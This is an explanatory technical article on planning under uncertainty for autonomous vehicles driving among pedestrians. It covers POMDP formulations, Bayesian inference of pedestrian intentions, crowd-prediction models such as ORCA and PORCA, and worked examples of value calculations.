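# Planning under uncertainty for autonomous vehicles among pedestrians

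## Why a vehicle among pedestrians must plan with incomplete knowledge

Planning under uncertainty for autonomous vehicles among pedestrians is the problem of choosing a vehicle's speed and steering, several times a second, around people whose next moves nobody can measure. Lanes, signals and crossings keep most people's movements predictable on ordinary roads, but prediction is harder on the last stretch of a trip, across a campus, a park or a hospital forecourt. In the early 2010s, researchers in Singapore began treating each pedestrian's destination as a hidden quantity, maintaining probabilities over the possible destinations, and choosing the vehicle's actions by looking ahead through many possible futures. Robotics groups still use this formulation in 2026.

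### Driving without lanes or right of way

The best-known early trials took place on a university plaza of about 70 by 60 metres. *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) describes people streaming across it between offices, shops, restaurants and a bus stop. The plaza has no markings to show a vehicle where to drive and no rule for who goes first. Cai's master's thesis from the same project, *Online POMDP Planning For Vehicle Navigation In Densely Populated Area* (2014), adds that temporarily parked cars and similar obstacles push walkers off their usual lines, so even regular visitors seem to move erratically.

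A vehicle driving among pedestrians has to be safe, reach its destination, and give its passengers a tolerable ride, and these aims conflict. Cai notes that the small tour-guide robots that had already worked among museum crowds could at worst touch someone, whereas the project's golf cart could kill. Cai's example of too much caution is the Navia, an early commercial shuttle for up to eight people, which stopped when it detected pedestrians in front. On a busy plaza someone is nearly always in front, so such a vehicle would make little progress. A vehicle that lurches forward at every gap and brakes whenever someone approaches may hurt nobody, but people may still refuse to board it.

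### What sensors measure and what they miss

Laser range-finders and cameras locate nearby people well. Bai and colleagues left measurement noise out of their model because they judged it too small to change many decisions, and Luo, Cai and colleagues (2018) made the same judgement for a robot scooter in *PORCA*. In *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026) are more explicit that this is a simplification, writing that real sensors are noisy but that assuming perfect positions isolates the effect of not knowing where people are going.

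The simplification is reasonable at walking pace with a clear view. It fails when something blocks the view, as Cai noted a dense crowd can. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) deals with a pedestrian who may be standing behind an obstacle, and its list of unknowns starts with a yes-or-no variable for whether anyone is there.

Better sensors would not reveal a pedestrian's intention, which in this literature means the place the pedestrian is heading for or the decision to stand still. Two people can walk side by side at the same speed, one to a bus stop and the other to a restaurant, and for several seconds a perfect sensor would record nearly the same thing for both. The vehicle has to act before their later movement shows where each is going.

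### Why the likelier guess can be the wrong basis for action

Bai and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a planner can fail by acting only on the likelier case. A vehicle approaches a pedestrian on a sidewalk. It can accelerate and pass if the pedestrian stays there, but should slow down if the pedestrian steps into the road. The planner's belief, its probability distribution over what it cannot observe, is 0.51 for staying and 0.49 for crossing, so it accelerates. Moments later the pedestrian begins to turn towards the road, and the belief shifts to 0.35 for staying and 0.65 for crossing. The planner now brakes, but the vehicle has gained speed and cannot stop in time.

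The estimate was sound at both moments. The mistake was to treat 0.51 as certainty and choose an action that left no room for the estimate to change. That room shrinks quickly as the vehicle speeds up. At the 0.5 m/s² that Bai and colleagues allowed for ordinary slowing, a vehicle needs 1 metre to stop from 1 m/s and 2.25 metres from 1.5 m/s, so one short burst of acceleration more than doubles the stopping distance.

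An example with invented penalties shows what a better planner would do. A collision has a penalty of 1,000, and braking at once has a penalty of 5 for lost time. If the pedestrian has a 0.49 probability of crossing, accelerating now has an expected penalty of 0.49 × 1,000 = 490, so braking is far better even though the pedestrian is slightly more likely to stay put. A planner that hedges in this way weighs each outcome by its consequences as well as its probability. A third option is to hold the present speed for a moment, while there is still room to stop, and decide after the next observation. If this has a penalty of 1 when the pedestrian stays and 6 when the pedestrian crosses, since the later braking is harder, its expected penalty is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 6 = 3.45, which is lower than the 5 for braking at once.

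The difference between 5 and 3.45 is the value of the coming observation. In this toy case, the observation fully resolves the uncertainty. A less informative one would be worth less, and one that came too late for the vehicle to stop would be worth nothing.

A reactive controller sets speed from the current distance to the nearest person and makes no predictions, so it cannot plan around what it may learn later. Acting on the pedestrian's most likely behaviour ignores the uncertainty that makes it worth learning more. *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance* (Bandyopadhyay, Jie and colleagues, 2013) reports that both approaches often fail to avoid people safely. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the problem with the second approach using an office robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of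 either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot remembers only the more likely floor, it has no reason to go and read a sign on the wall to check.

### The decision model, part by part

The standard way to formalise such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions over time when part of the true state is hidden. Most roboticists follow the definition by Kaelbling and colleagues, which has seven parts when the discount factor is included, usually written $(S, A, Z, T, O, R, \gamma)$.

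Each state in the set $S$ describes everything that matters for what happens next. For Bai and colleagues, a state contains the vehicle's position, heading and speed, and each pedestrian's position, walking speed and intention. An intention is either one of the five destinations on their map, labelled A to E, or F for standing still. The planner considers at most the six nearest people. With six, there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ combinations of intentions for a single arrangement of people on the plaza.

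$A$ is the set of actions, which in the golf-cart model are accelerate, maintain speed, and decelerate. A separate component handles steering. Gupta and colleagues add a sudden-braking action, and one version of their planner also includes the steering angle.

$Z$ is the set of observations the vehicle can receive after an action. On the plaza, each observation includes the vehicle's own position and speed and the pedestrians' positions, but not their intentions.

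$T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the vehicle takes action $a$. In the model, the vehicle drives on for a fixed short time with a little random error. Bai and colleagues assume that a pedestrian steps towards the intended destination with some random deviation in direction. "Markov" in the name means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state includes intentions because without them a person's next step would also depend on the route walked so far.

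$O(s', a, z)$ is the probability of receiving reading $z$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. On the plaza, $O$ is almost trivial because the model treats positions as exact. Evidence about intentions therefore comes indirectly, through $T$, because people with different destinations tend to take different visible steps.

The reward $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and designers use it to define good driving. Bai and colleagues set a very large penalty for having a pedestrian within a small distance of the vehicle, a large reward for reaching the destination, and small penalties for driving below top speed and for each change of speed. In the values published by Luo and colleagues, the penalty is $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at speed $v$, 0.1 for each speed change, and up to 1 per time step for driving below the maximum speed, reaching 1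 when the vehicle is stationary. Hitting someone at 1 m/s therefore carries a penalty of 1,500, the same as standing still for 1,500 time steps.

Such a model assigns a very high penalty to collisions, which the planner weighs against progress. Designers disagree about which collisions to penalise. Luo and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 500 for contact even when the vehicle is stationary. Gupta and colleagues apply no penalty when the robot is stationary, on the principle that a robot at rest is not at fault. A stopped robot therefore avoids the penalty entirely in their model, but not in Luo's.

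The last element is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to rewards further in the future. With a factor of 0.95, a penalty 20 steps ahead counts for about 36 per cent of an immediate one. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at each step, which gives the same expected total reward.

Newer planners keep this structure but change its components. In *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner for general driving, the hidden part of the state is each road user's whole future trajectory. A learned predictor assigns probabilities to those trajectories. The planner has nine actions, each combining a reference path with a sideways shift of up to a metre.

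### Belief, policy and value

Since the planner never has the true state, it works from the belief $b$, which in general covers every part of the state. On the plaza, the planner treats positions as exact, so the belief reduces to six probabilities per pedestrian, one for each intention. The planner revises these by Bayes' rule as each new position comes in. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes this split between visible positions and hidden intentions as mixed observability, and gives efficiency as the reason for it.

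Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly computed belief summarises the whole past. Given the present probabilities, more detail about earlier readings or actions would not improve the estimate of the current state. The planner can therefore discard its history, which makes beliefs practical.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to every belief: $a = \pi(b)$. It differs from a fixed plan such as "accelerate for three seconds", because it also covers what to do if the pedestrian turns. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, starting from the present belief:

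$$V_\pi(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R\big(s_t, \pi(b_t)\big) \;\middle|\; b_0 = b\right]$$

The planner starts with belief $b$. At each step $t$, it takes the action the policy assigns to its current belief and collects a reward, which is multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step elapsed. The policy's value is the sum of these discounted rewards, averaged over what the planner cannot foresee, namely people's hidden intentions, the random part of their movement, and future readings. The best policy has the highest value.

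The most important term is $b_t$, because the formula evaluates each future action at the belief the vehicle will hold at that time, which will include observations it has not yet made. This is why holding speed scored better than braking in the earlier numerical example, and why a planner that maximises this value needs no separate rule for caution. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish between acting and gathering information, since any action may do both.

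How much a vehicle can do to gather information depends on the pedestrian model. In the model of Bai and colleagues, people ignore the vehicle, so its actions don't affect what it learns about their destinations, only whether it can still use that information once it has it. If the model lets people respond, the vehicle can learn from their reactions to its movements. The 2022 survey describes work in which pedestrians are either "reckless" or "cautious", and the computed policy has the vehicle gather evidence about a pedestrian's type when that evidence is worth having.

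Planners cannot compute the best policy exactly for a crowded plaza, so they approximate it by searching a tree of possible futures from the current belief.

### Paths, speed profiles and the limits of a car

Wheels impose a further restriction. A pedestrian can step sideways. A car cannot, because its rear wheels roll only in the direction they point and would have to slide. Gupta and colleagues describe their robot with three equations:

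$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the position, $\theta$ the heading, $v$ the speed, $L$ the distance between the axles and $\phi$ the steering angle. A dot marks a rate of change. The first two equations allow the car to move only along its heading. The third ties turning to speed, so a stationary car cannot rotate. Roboticists call such a constraint nonholonomic.

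That robot has a wheelbase of 0.75 metres and a maximum steering angle of 0.475 radians, so its tightest turn has a radius of about 1.46 metres. It has to start dodging early because driving a full metre on that arc moves it only about 33 centimetres to the side.

A path is the curve the vehicle will follow across the ground, with no times attached. A speed profile gives the speed at each point along it. Together they determine where the vehicle will be at every moment, so the same path can be safe with one speed profile and dangerous with another. Kant and Zucker (1986), in *Toward Efficient Trajectory Planning*, proposed first finding a path that avoids fixed obstacles, then choosing a velocity along it that avoids moving ones. The second problem is much smaller because the planner only has to decide how far along the path the vehicle should be at each time.

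Planners for crowds inherited the idea of path-first planning, which fixes a path and then searches only over speed. Joint planning searches over steering and speed together. LaValle (2020) points out in *The Velocity-Tuning Method* that path-first algorithms are not complete, meaning they can fail to find a solution that exists. If a pedestrian stops to talk in the middle of the chosen path, no speed profile will get the vehicle past, though a slight change of course might.

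## How planners predict pedestrians and infer where they are going

Path-first and joint planning both depend on a forecast of where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. In the Singapore work, the forecast combines a list of places a pedestrian might be heading for with a model that predicts their next step towards each place.

### A short list of destinations

Bai and colleagues marked a bus stop and the entrances to offices, shops and restaurants as the five destinations on their plaza. In their straight-line pedestrian model, a person with walking speed $v$ moves $v\,\Delta t$ towards the destination in each time step $\Delta t$. The speed stays fixed while the planner computes one decision but may change before the next. A person who intends to stand still makes only small random movements.

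The rule ignores walls, other people and the vehicle. Bai and colleagues called it "very basic" and planned to learn a richer one from data. It takes little computation, which matters for a planner that simulates six people many steps ahead, three times a second. It also takes account of where a person is going, which extrapolating from their current velocity does not. If someone steps sideways around a parked motorcycle on the way to the bus stop, extrapolation predicts that they will continue at an angle, while the goal-based model predicts that they will turn back towards the stop.

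The 2026 planner by Gupta and colleagues still relies on a list of possible destinations and gives each one the same probability when the robot first detects a pedestrian.

### From footsteps to probabilities

When a pedestrian moves from $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$, the vehicle revises its belief about each intention $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(g) = \eta \; p(x', y' \mid x, y, v, g)\; b(g)$$

The planner multiplies the old probability $b(g)$ by the probability that someone with intention $g$ would have taken the step the sensors recorded. The constant $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

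An invented example with two hypotheses illustrates the rule. A pedestrian has been walking at 1.2 m/s, the speed Luo and colleagues assume. The planner expects the pedestrian to move 0.4 metres in the next third of a second if they keep walking, and not at all if they are stopping. It gives a probability of 0.8 to walking on and 0.2 to standing still, and its prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. The next reading shows that the pedestrian moved 0.1 metres.

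The probability of an error $e$ is proportional to $\exp(-e^2 / (2 \times 0.15^2))$. The prediction for walking on was wrong by 0.3 metres, which gives 0.135, and the prediction for standing still was wrong by 0.1 metres, which gives 0.801. Multiplying by the earlier probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.108 for walking on and 0.2 × 0.801 = 0.160 for standing still. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of standing still is about 0.60. A second reading of 0.1 metres raises it to about 0.90.

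The belief reversed in two-thirds of a second because each short step was about six times as likely if the pedestrian was standing still as if they were walking on. Evidence about direction often builds up more slowly. Suppose two shop doors are 5 metres apart and a pedestrian 30 metres away walks straight to one of them. The predicted steps towards the two doors end less than 7 centimetres apart, which is under half the assumed error, so the first step favours the correct door by only about 10 per cent. Starting from equal odds, the planner needs about six seconds to reach a probability of 0.9, and the pedestrian walks 7 metres in that time. The delay matters when only one of the two routes crosses the vehicle's path.

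Walking speed is a weak point in the update. Bai and colleagues had no probabilistic model of speed changes, so they estimated speed with a running average that gives more weight to recent movement. As a pedestrian slows, the average falls, so the walking hypotheses predict shorter steps and fit the evidence better than they should. If the newest reading had half the weight in the example above, the speed estimate would drop to 0.75 m/s after the first short step, and the second short step would raise the probability of standing still to only 0.66 instead of 0.90.

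### Keeping up with a change of mind

The pedestrian model of Bai and colleagues has no rule for people who change their destination, so the planner can respond to a change only by updating its belief, and strict use of Bayes' rule makes this slow. If the pedestrian in the example first takes ten ordinary steps of 0.4 metres, the probability of standing still falls from 0.2 to about one in ten thousand trillion. If the pedestrian then slows to movements of 0.1 metres, the planner needs 21 readings, or seven seconds, before standing still becomes the more likely hypothesis. A probability that reached exactly zero would never recover, because every later update multiplies it.

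Bai and colleagues therefore add a small smoothing factor that keeps every intention's probability above zero. With an illustrative floor of 0.01, the belief would reflect the same pedestrian's change of mind after three readings, or one second. With six intentions, however, that floor prevents the planner from ever being more than 95 per cent sure of any of them.

In one run on the golf cart, a pedestrian who seemed to be heading for destination D or E slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The estimated probabilities of D and E fell, and the probability of standing still rose until it was the highest. The vehicle kept slowing down even then, and accelerated past the pedestrian only once that probability was high. Bai and colleagues attribute the delay to the remaining uncertainty and the severe consequences of a wrong guess. This single run does not show how often the tracker detects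 such changes in time.

### Why better forecasts alone leave a robot frozen

Models that assume pedestrians walk in straight lines leave out how people make way for others. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause argued that this omission, more than poor forecasting, causes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) gives the full argument.

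Researchers usually attributed the problem to uncertainty. A forecast of one person's position spreads out with time, and within a few seconds the places where a few people might be can cover the whole floor. Researchers therefore tried to narrow the spread, either with better models of individuals or by capping the predicted uncertainty.

Trautman considers a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk, but whose actions do not change those paths. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining route gets worse, and in a dense enough crowd no acceptable route is left. Uncertainty adds to the problem because each person could be anywhere in a larger area, but the robot can get stuck even without it.

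Even in a sparse crowd, a planner with near-perfect predictions must steer the robot around a whole row of people walking shoulder to shoulder towards it, although they would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that planned as if people would not make room for it swerved so far to avoid them that it hit a wall.

People get through dense crowds by adjusting to one another. Trautman models this with a joint probability distribution over all paths, including the robot's, in which everyone makes some room for others. If a particular person does not move aside, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around. Trautman rejects predicting everyone's path given the robot's path, on the assumption that people will give way, because it would make the robot overaggressive and possibly dangerous. Trautman tested planners in a university dining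 hall over a total of 488 runs, and the planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version.

The argument is convincing for planners that treat other people's paths as fixed, but Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts help below some density. A gap may also open as people walk on if the vehicle can wait and replan, though Trautman thinks this is unlikely once the space is full. *Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing at densities of up to one person per square metre without relying on cooperation. It identifies which pedestrians around a robot might cause it to freeze. *Frozone* concedes that avoiding the problem entirely in denser crowds is hard unless people cooperate.

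A cooperative model also has to specify how far people will move to make room. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) represents this by the width of each person's probability distribution over paths. Someone who has already moved far from their preferred path gets a narrower distribution, because they will probably not move much further.

### How PORCA predicts a step

A planner that searches a belief tree needs a rule for mutual avoidance that it can apply one step at a time, thousands of times per decision. Luo and colleagues built one called PORCA (Pedestrian ORCA). ORCA, or optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, is an earlier method for predicting how multiple moving agents avoid one another. PORCA keeps the list of destinations but uses each one only to set a preferred velocity, which is 1.2 m/s straight towards the destination, or zero for someone who intends to stand still. It then predicts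 the velocity the person will actually adopt.

It begins with the velocity obstacle, which for two people A and B is the set of all velocities of A relative to B that would make them collide within a chosen time $\tau$. On a plane of velocities, this set is a cone with its tip cut off. Suppose A and B are 6 metres apart and walking straight towards each other, each at 1.2 m/s. Each is a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres, and $\tau$ is 4 seconds. Their relative velocity is 2.4 m/s, well inside the cone. The smallest change that takes it out of the cone, written $u$, is about 0.24 m/s and almost entirely sideways. Over the 2.5 seconds their centres would take to meet, this adds up to 0.6 metres, just enough for the two discs to pass.

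ORCA divides the change equally between them, so A must alter course by at least 0.12 m/s and B by the same amount in the opposite direction. With $v_A$ as A's current velocity and $n$ as the direction pointing out of the cone at the nearest point of its edge, A's permitted velocities are those that satisfy

$$\left(v - \left(v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}u\right)\right)\cdot n \;\ge\; 0$$

The velocities that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a line, forming a half-plane. Each other person or vehicle nearby adds its own line. Among the velocities that satisfy all of these constraints, ORCA chooses the one closest to A's preferred velocity, using linear programming, a fast method.

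Luo and colleagues found that this last rule makes simulated people stop when real people would walk around an obstacle. Suppose that a walker whose way is blocked can either stop or step sideways at 1.2 m/s. The squared distance from the preferred velocity is 1.44 for stopping and 2.88 for stepping sideways, so ORCA predicts that the walker will stop. PORCA adds a penalty for losing speed:

$$v^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{v}\left\{\|v - v^{\text{pref}}\|^2 + \frac{1}{\varrho}\,\Big|\,\|v\|^2 - \|v^{\text{pref}}\|^2\Big|\right\}$$

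The minimum is again over the permitted velocities. The variable $\varrho$ is the walker's patience, which starts at 1, where stopping and sidestepping both have a cost of 2.88. While the walker moves at less than a fifth of the preferred speed, patience decays exponentially to a floor of 0.1. At that floor, the cost of stopping is 15.84 and the cost of sidestepping is still 2.88, so the model predicts a detour. Patience returns to 1 once the walker is moving again.

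Luo and colleagues call ORCA's fault the "freezing pedestrian" problem, a prediction error in which the model predicts that someone will stand still when they would in fact walk around. The freezing robot problem, by contrast, lies in the vehicle's own choices and can arise even when every prediction is exact. The prediction error can contribute to it, since a planner may wait for people it predicts will stand still in its path.

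PORCA also changes ORCA to account for vehicles being unable to sidestep. Under ORCA, a pedestrian close to a car could expect the car to move sideways out of the way. In PORCA, the pedestrian's share of the avoidance is one half until the vehicle is within 1.5 metres, then rises linearly as the gap closes, reaching about 0.73 at 0.75 metres and 0.95 at contact. This fits the mechanics of a car, but it also makes the planner rely on pedestrians most when they are in most danger.

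### What the prediction test measured

To check PORCA's predictions, Luo and colleagues filmed a campus plaza and labelled 46 pedestrian trajectories by hand. Each model predicted 3 seconds of movement, and a prediction counted as successful if its average distance from the true positions was below 0.4 metres. The last column shows the published success rates converted into numbers of trajectories.

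| Model | What it assumes about a pedestrian | Success rate | Successes out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Keeps the present velocity | 0.521 | 24 |
| Preferred velocity | Walks straight to the goal | 0.674 | 31 |
| ORCA | Also shares avoidance equally | 0.760 | 35 |
| PORCA | Also has patience and a changing share of avoidance | 0.804 | 37 |

Using the pedestrian's goal yields seven more successes than assuming constant velocity, and modeling mutual avoidance adds another four. PORCA's own additions contribute two more, too few to establish that they improve prediction. Luo and colleagues show one scene in which a moving vehicle blocks a pedestrian and only PORCA predicts that he will go around it at the same speed.

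The researchers took the true goals from the recorded trajectories and gave them to the models that need one. The test therefore measured how well each model predicts movement when the destination is known, but not how well a vehicle infers the destination, which is what the belief is for. On the road, inferring the wrong goal would reduce the advantage of the three goal-based models over constant velocity, and could reverse it.

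In simulation, vehicles reached their destinations faster when the planner used PORCA than when it used straight-line predictions, but travel time does not measure how accurately PORCA predicts real pedestrians.

### Missing goals, inattentive people and groups

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even when none of them is right. Suppose that a pedestrian is walking to a place missing from the list, and that one listed goal lies 40 degrees to the left of the true direction and another 60 degrees to the right. With the step lengths and errors used earlier, and equal starting probabilities, three steps put more than 99 per cent of the probability on the left-hand goal. Three seconds later the pedestrian would be almost 2.5 metres from the predicted position. Smoothing cannot help, because it only moves probability among the listed goals. A planner could detect the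 problem by checking whether every listed goal fits the recent steps badly. It would have to check before rescaling by the constant $\eta$, which removes this information.

The PORCA team acknowledged this in the paper on its next model, *GAMMA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019), which lists three faults of fixed goals. Someone must specify them again for each new place, people may be going somewhere other than the specified goals, and a simulated walker can get stuck behind a large obstacle between it and its goal. GAMMA replaces destinations with two intentions, keeping the current velocity and keeping the current acceleration, and uses recent positions to infer which one applies. On recordings from an unsignalised junction with cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, its average error over 4.8 seconds was 0.64 metres. When the researchers removed this inference and assumed that everyone keeps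 their current velocity, the error rose to 0.96 metres. These intentions don't require a map of destinations such as shop doors, but they don't help predict a turn before a person starts it.

GAMMA also drops PORCA's assumption that everyone notices everyone else. It gives each person one radius of attention in front and another behind, and infers both radii and the share of avoidance the person takes on. Switching off the inference of either attention or avoidance share raised the average error by only about a centimetre. Attention may matter little, but average error over ordinary traffic is a poor test of this, because people who fail to step aside while looking at a phone are rare in such recordings and contribute little to the mean. A vehicle that relies on pedestrians to take a 0.95 share of avoidance would be most likely to hit one of these people.

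Groups cause a different error. Bai and colleagues' planner updates its belief about each pedestrian separately, as if people chose their destinations independently. Suppose three friends are walking together and each has a 0.7 probability of crossing the vehicle's path. The planner would calculate a 0.97 probability that at least one will cross. If the friends stay together, the probability is only 0.7, so the planner is more cautious than it needs to be. Pairwise avoidance rules can make a planner not cautious enough, because they don't stop the friends from separating to let the vehicle through. People do sometimes separate, and one of Trautman's recordings shows a row of walkers spreading out to let someone through from the other direction.

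A planner can treat each pedestrian's willingness to cooperate as a hidden variable and infer it, rather than assume it. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) simulates a hall in which some people are shy and avoid the robot, while others are curious and approach it. The robot infers which people are which from their movements, and it can yell. When everyone was shy, the robot averaged 77 steps and bumped into nobody. When everyone was curious, it averaged 124 steps, 0.8 bumps and 12 yells per run. Once the robot infers that people are shy, it heads straight for its goal even when someone is in the way, so it relies heavily on that inference being right. People may also learn that a cautious vehicle will always stop for them, in which case their willingness to yield depends on the vehicle's reputation as well as their own character.

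### Learned predictors with many possible futures

Neural networks trained on recorded walks can replace both the goal list and the movement rule. However, *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller et al., 2019) reported that extrapolating a person's current velocity could beat the leading networks of the time. In its analysis, a pedestrian's earlier movements added no useful information, and interactions between people were too complex to predict. The paper also found that networks learned the layout of the places they were trained on, which made their predictions worse elsewhere.

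The networks have since become much more accurate. The standard test uses the ETH and UCY recordings of pedestrians on university plazas and shopping streets, with predictions 4.8 seconds ahead. In 2019, the version of GAMMA that drew 20 guesses had an average error of 0.33 metres, counting only the best guess for each person. *TSCA-Net* (2026) reports an average error of about 0.15 metres even for the basic network it builds on. It also produces a heat map of likely destinations over an image of the scene, so nobody has to list them by hand, and then draws 20 possible paths.

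*TrajEvo* (2025), which uses a language model to evolve prediction rules, reports that hand-written rules more complex than constant velocity generally predict worse on these recordings than constant velocity itself. One of these rules treats people as pushed and pulled by social forces. The evolved rules beat the hand-written ones but are less accurate than the best specialised networks. These findings are compatible with PORCA's better results on the Singapore plaza, where the models received the pedestrians' true goals and a vehicle was moving among them. ETH and UCY contain only pedestrians, so they can't show how people respond to a vehicle.

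Scoring only the best of 20 guesses has a more serious drawback for planning, because a network that fans out paths in every direction can score well even if 19 of them are wrong. Luo and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that choosing the closest guess requires knowledge of what happened afterwards, which a vehicle does not have. When they scored the average of 20 guesses from one well-known network, its error in the ETH scene rose from 0.81 to 0.96 metres. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) makes the same objection, since a robot must act on all its predictions before it learns which was right. A planner that weighs outcomes needs correct probabilities as well as one accurate path. If a dangerous path has a true probability of 0.3 but appears only once in 20 guesses, the planner will underestimate the risk.

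The standard recordings are also small, according to the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The survey still finds consistent improvement on them, with predictors based on language models now in the lead. Tests on data from moving robots better show how a predictor will work on a vehicle. In *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*, Liu and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) trained a network to predict varied possible paths and tested it on the standard ETH and UCY recordings and on recordings from a mobile robot. They found moderate gains on the standard recordings, with more consistent accuracy about where people end up, and report that the method also performed well on the robot's recordings.

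Connecting such a network to a belief-tree planner brings back the problem Trautman identified. In *Vec-QMDP*, which takes its belief from a learned predictor, the other road users follow their sampled paths whatever the vehicle does. Each plan therefore treats people as moving obstacles that will not yield, and the vehicle can find out whether they yield only when it replans. Letting people respond to the vehicle within the search would require a new prediction at every simulated step. In 2019 tests by Luo and colleagues, GAMMA predicted a trajectory in 0.39 milliseconds, compared with 3.15 milliseconds for a neural network processing one case at a time. Faster hardware has since reduced both times, but they still add up when a planner simulates thousands of futures.

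### The pedestrian as a limited decision-maker

In PORCA, pedestrians see everything and react instantly. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its simulated pedestrian human limits and lets it learn how to cross a road. The pedestrian is the decision-maker in its own POMDP, in which the vehicles' true motion is hidden.

The simulated pedestrian perceives only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and estimates their distance with some error. It reconsiders its choice every 0.3 seconds, and a change of movement takes effect after about 0.35 seconds. It can stop, walk at 1.2 m/s, run at 3 m/s or step back at 2 m/s. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for waiting, running and coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. The researchers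 trained it by trial and error in CARLA, a driving simulator, among 35 to 45 vehicles that did not yield to pedestrians.

Wang and colleagues then looked for ten behaviours that earlier studies had documented in real people, and report that all ten appeared without explicit programming. Across 6,000 simulated runs, pedestrians clearly hesitated more often as traffic grew denser, and more often turned back after stepping out. The odds of hesitating rose almost twelvefold with each step up in density. Running increased only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The simulated pedestrians were also more willing to cross when a vehicle would take longer to arrive, and after a long wait they accepted gaps they had first refused. The tests of waiting and gaps were smaller, with 100 trials per condition.

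Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian shows the same trends as human crossing data but with different timings, which they attribute partly to different starting positions and to vehicles whose speed varies. It was hit in 7.5 per cent of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3 per cent for CARLA's built-in pedestrian. On a map it had not trained on, the rate was 9.5 per cent before further training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real pedestrians are hit far less often.

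The scoring may explain part of the gap. Training used a discount factor of 0.99. If that applies to each 0.3-second decision, a ten-second wait reduces the 40 points for crossing to about 29, and the time penalty removes nearly 2 more. Crossing at once then scores better unless the risk of a collision exceeds roughly 8 per cent, which few people would accept to save ten seconds.

The model's scope is a larger obstacle for a vehicle on a plaza. The simulated pedestrian's destination is always a given side of the road, so the model covers when a person will go but not where. It is also limited to single pedestrians at marked crossings, with no groups and no response to traffic lights. Wang and colleagues designed it as a test partner for automated vehicles. Its hesitations and retreats are useful for that purpose, because a planner tuned only on steady walkers would first encounter them on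 the road.

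## How the planner chooses a speed

The speed planner of Bai and colleagues chooses every third of a second whether the golf cart should accelerate, maintain speed or decelerate along its path. Each acceleration or deceleration, at 0.5 m/s², changes the speed by about 0.17 m/s, so the cart needs nine accelerations in a row to go from rest to its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

The reward function scores the results on collisions, progress and smoothness. For progress, the planner adds $(v - v_{\max})/v_{\max}$ at every step, which is −0.5 at half the top speed and −1 at a standstill. The planner looks 90 steps (30 seconds) ahead, so an action that gains a fraction of a point now can lose far more later.

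### One decision worked by hand

The value of an action depends on what the vehicle does afterwards, so the planner calculates backwards from the end of the tree. Each step of this calculation is called a backup. In the earlier example with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49, the penalties for waiting were given, but a planner has to calculate them.

Suppose that a pedestrian has a 0.49 probability of crossing and that the vehicle can pass now or slow down and look. Passing now has a penalty of 0 if the pedestrian stays on the pavement and 1,000 if the pedestrian crosses. Slowing down has a penalty of 1. After looking, the vehicle can either pass, with a penalty of 1 if the pedestrian stays and 1,000 if the pedestrian crosses, or stop and wait, with a penalty of 4. For now, the example assumes that looking reveals for certain whether the pedestrian will cross, and it ignores discounting.

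The calculation starts with the later decision. If the vehicle has seen that the pedestrian is staying, passing is best, with a value of −1. If it has seen that the pedestrian is crossing, stopping is best, with a value of −4. The penalty for slowing down lowers these values to −2 and −5. The value of slowing down is therefore 0.51 × (−2) + 0.49 × (−5) = −3.47. The value of passing now is 0.49 × (−1,000) = −490, so the planner slows down.

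Bellman's equation states the same calculation for any belief:

$$V(b) = \max_{a}\left\{\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{z} p(z \mid b,a)\, V\big(\tau(b,a,z)\big)\right\}$$

The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the belief. The second averages over the observations that might follow, since the planner does not control them, and $\tau(b,a,z)$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $z$. The planner chooses the action that maximizes the total.

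If $p$ is the probability that the pedestrian crosses, passing now has a value of $-1000p$ and slowing down has a value of $-(2 + 3p)$. Passing is therefore better only when $p$ is below $2/997$, or about 0.2 per cent. With a collision penalty of 500, the threshold would be about 0.4 per cent, so the penalty determines how much risk the planner accepts.

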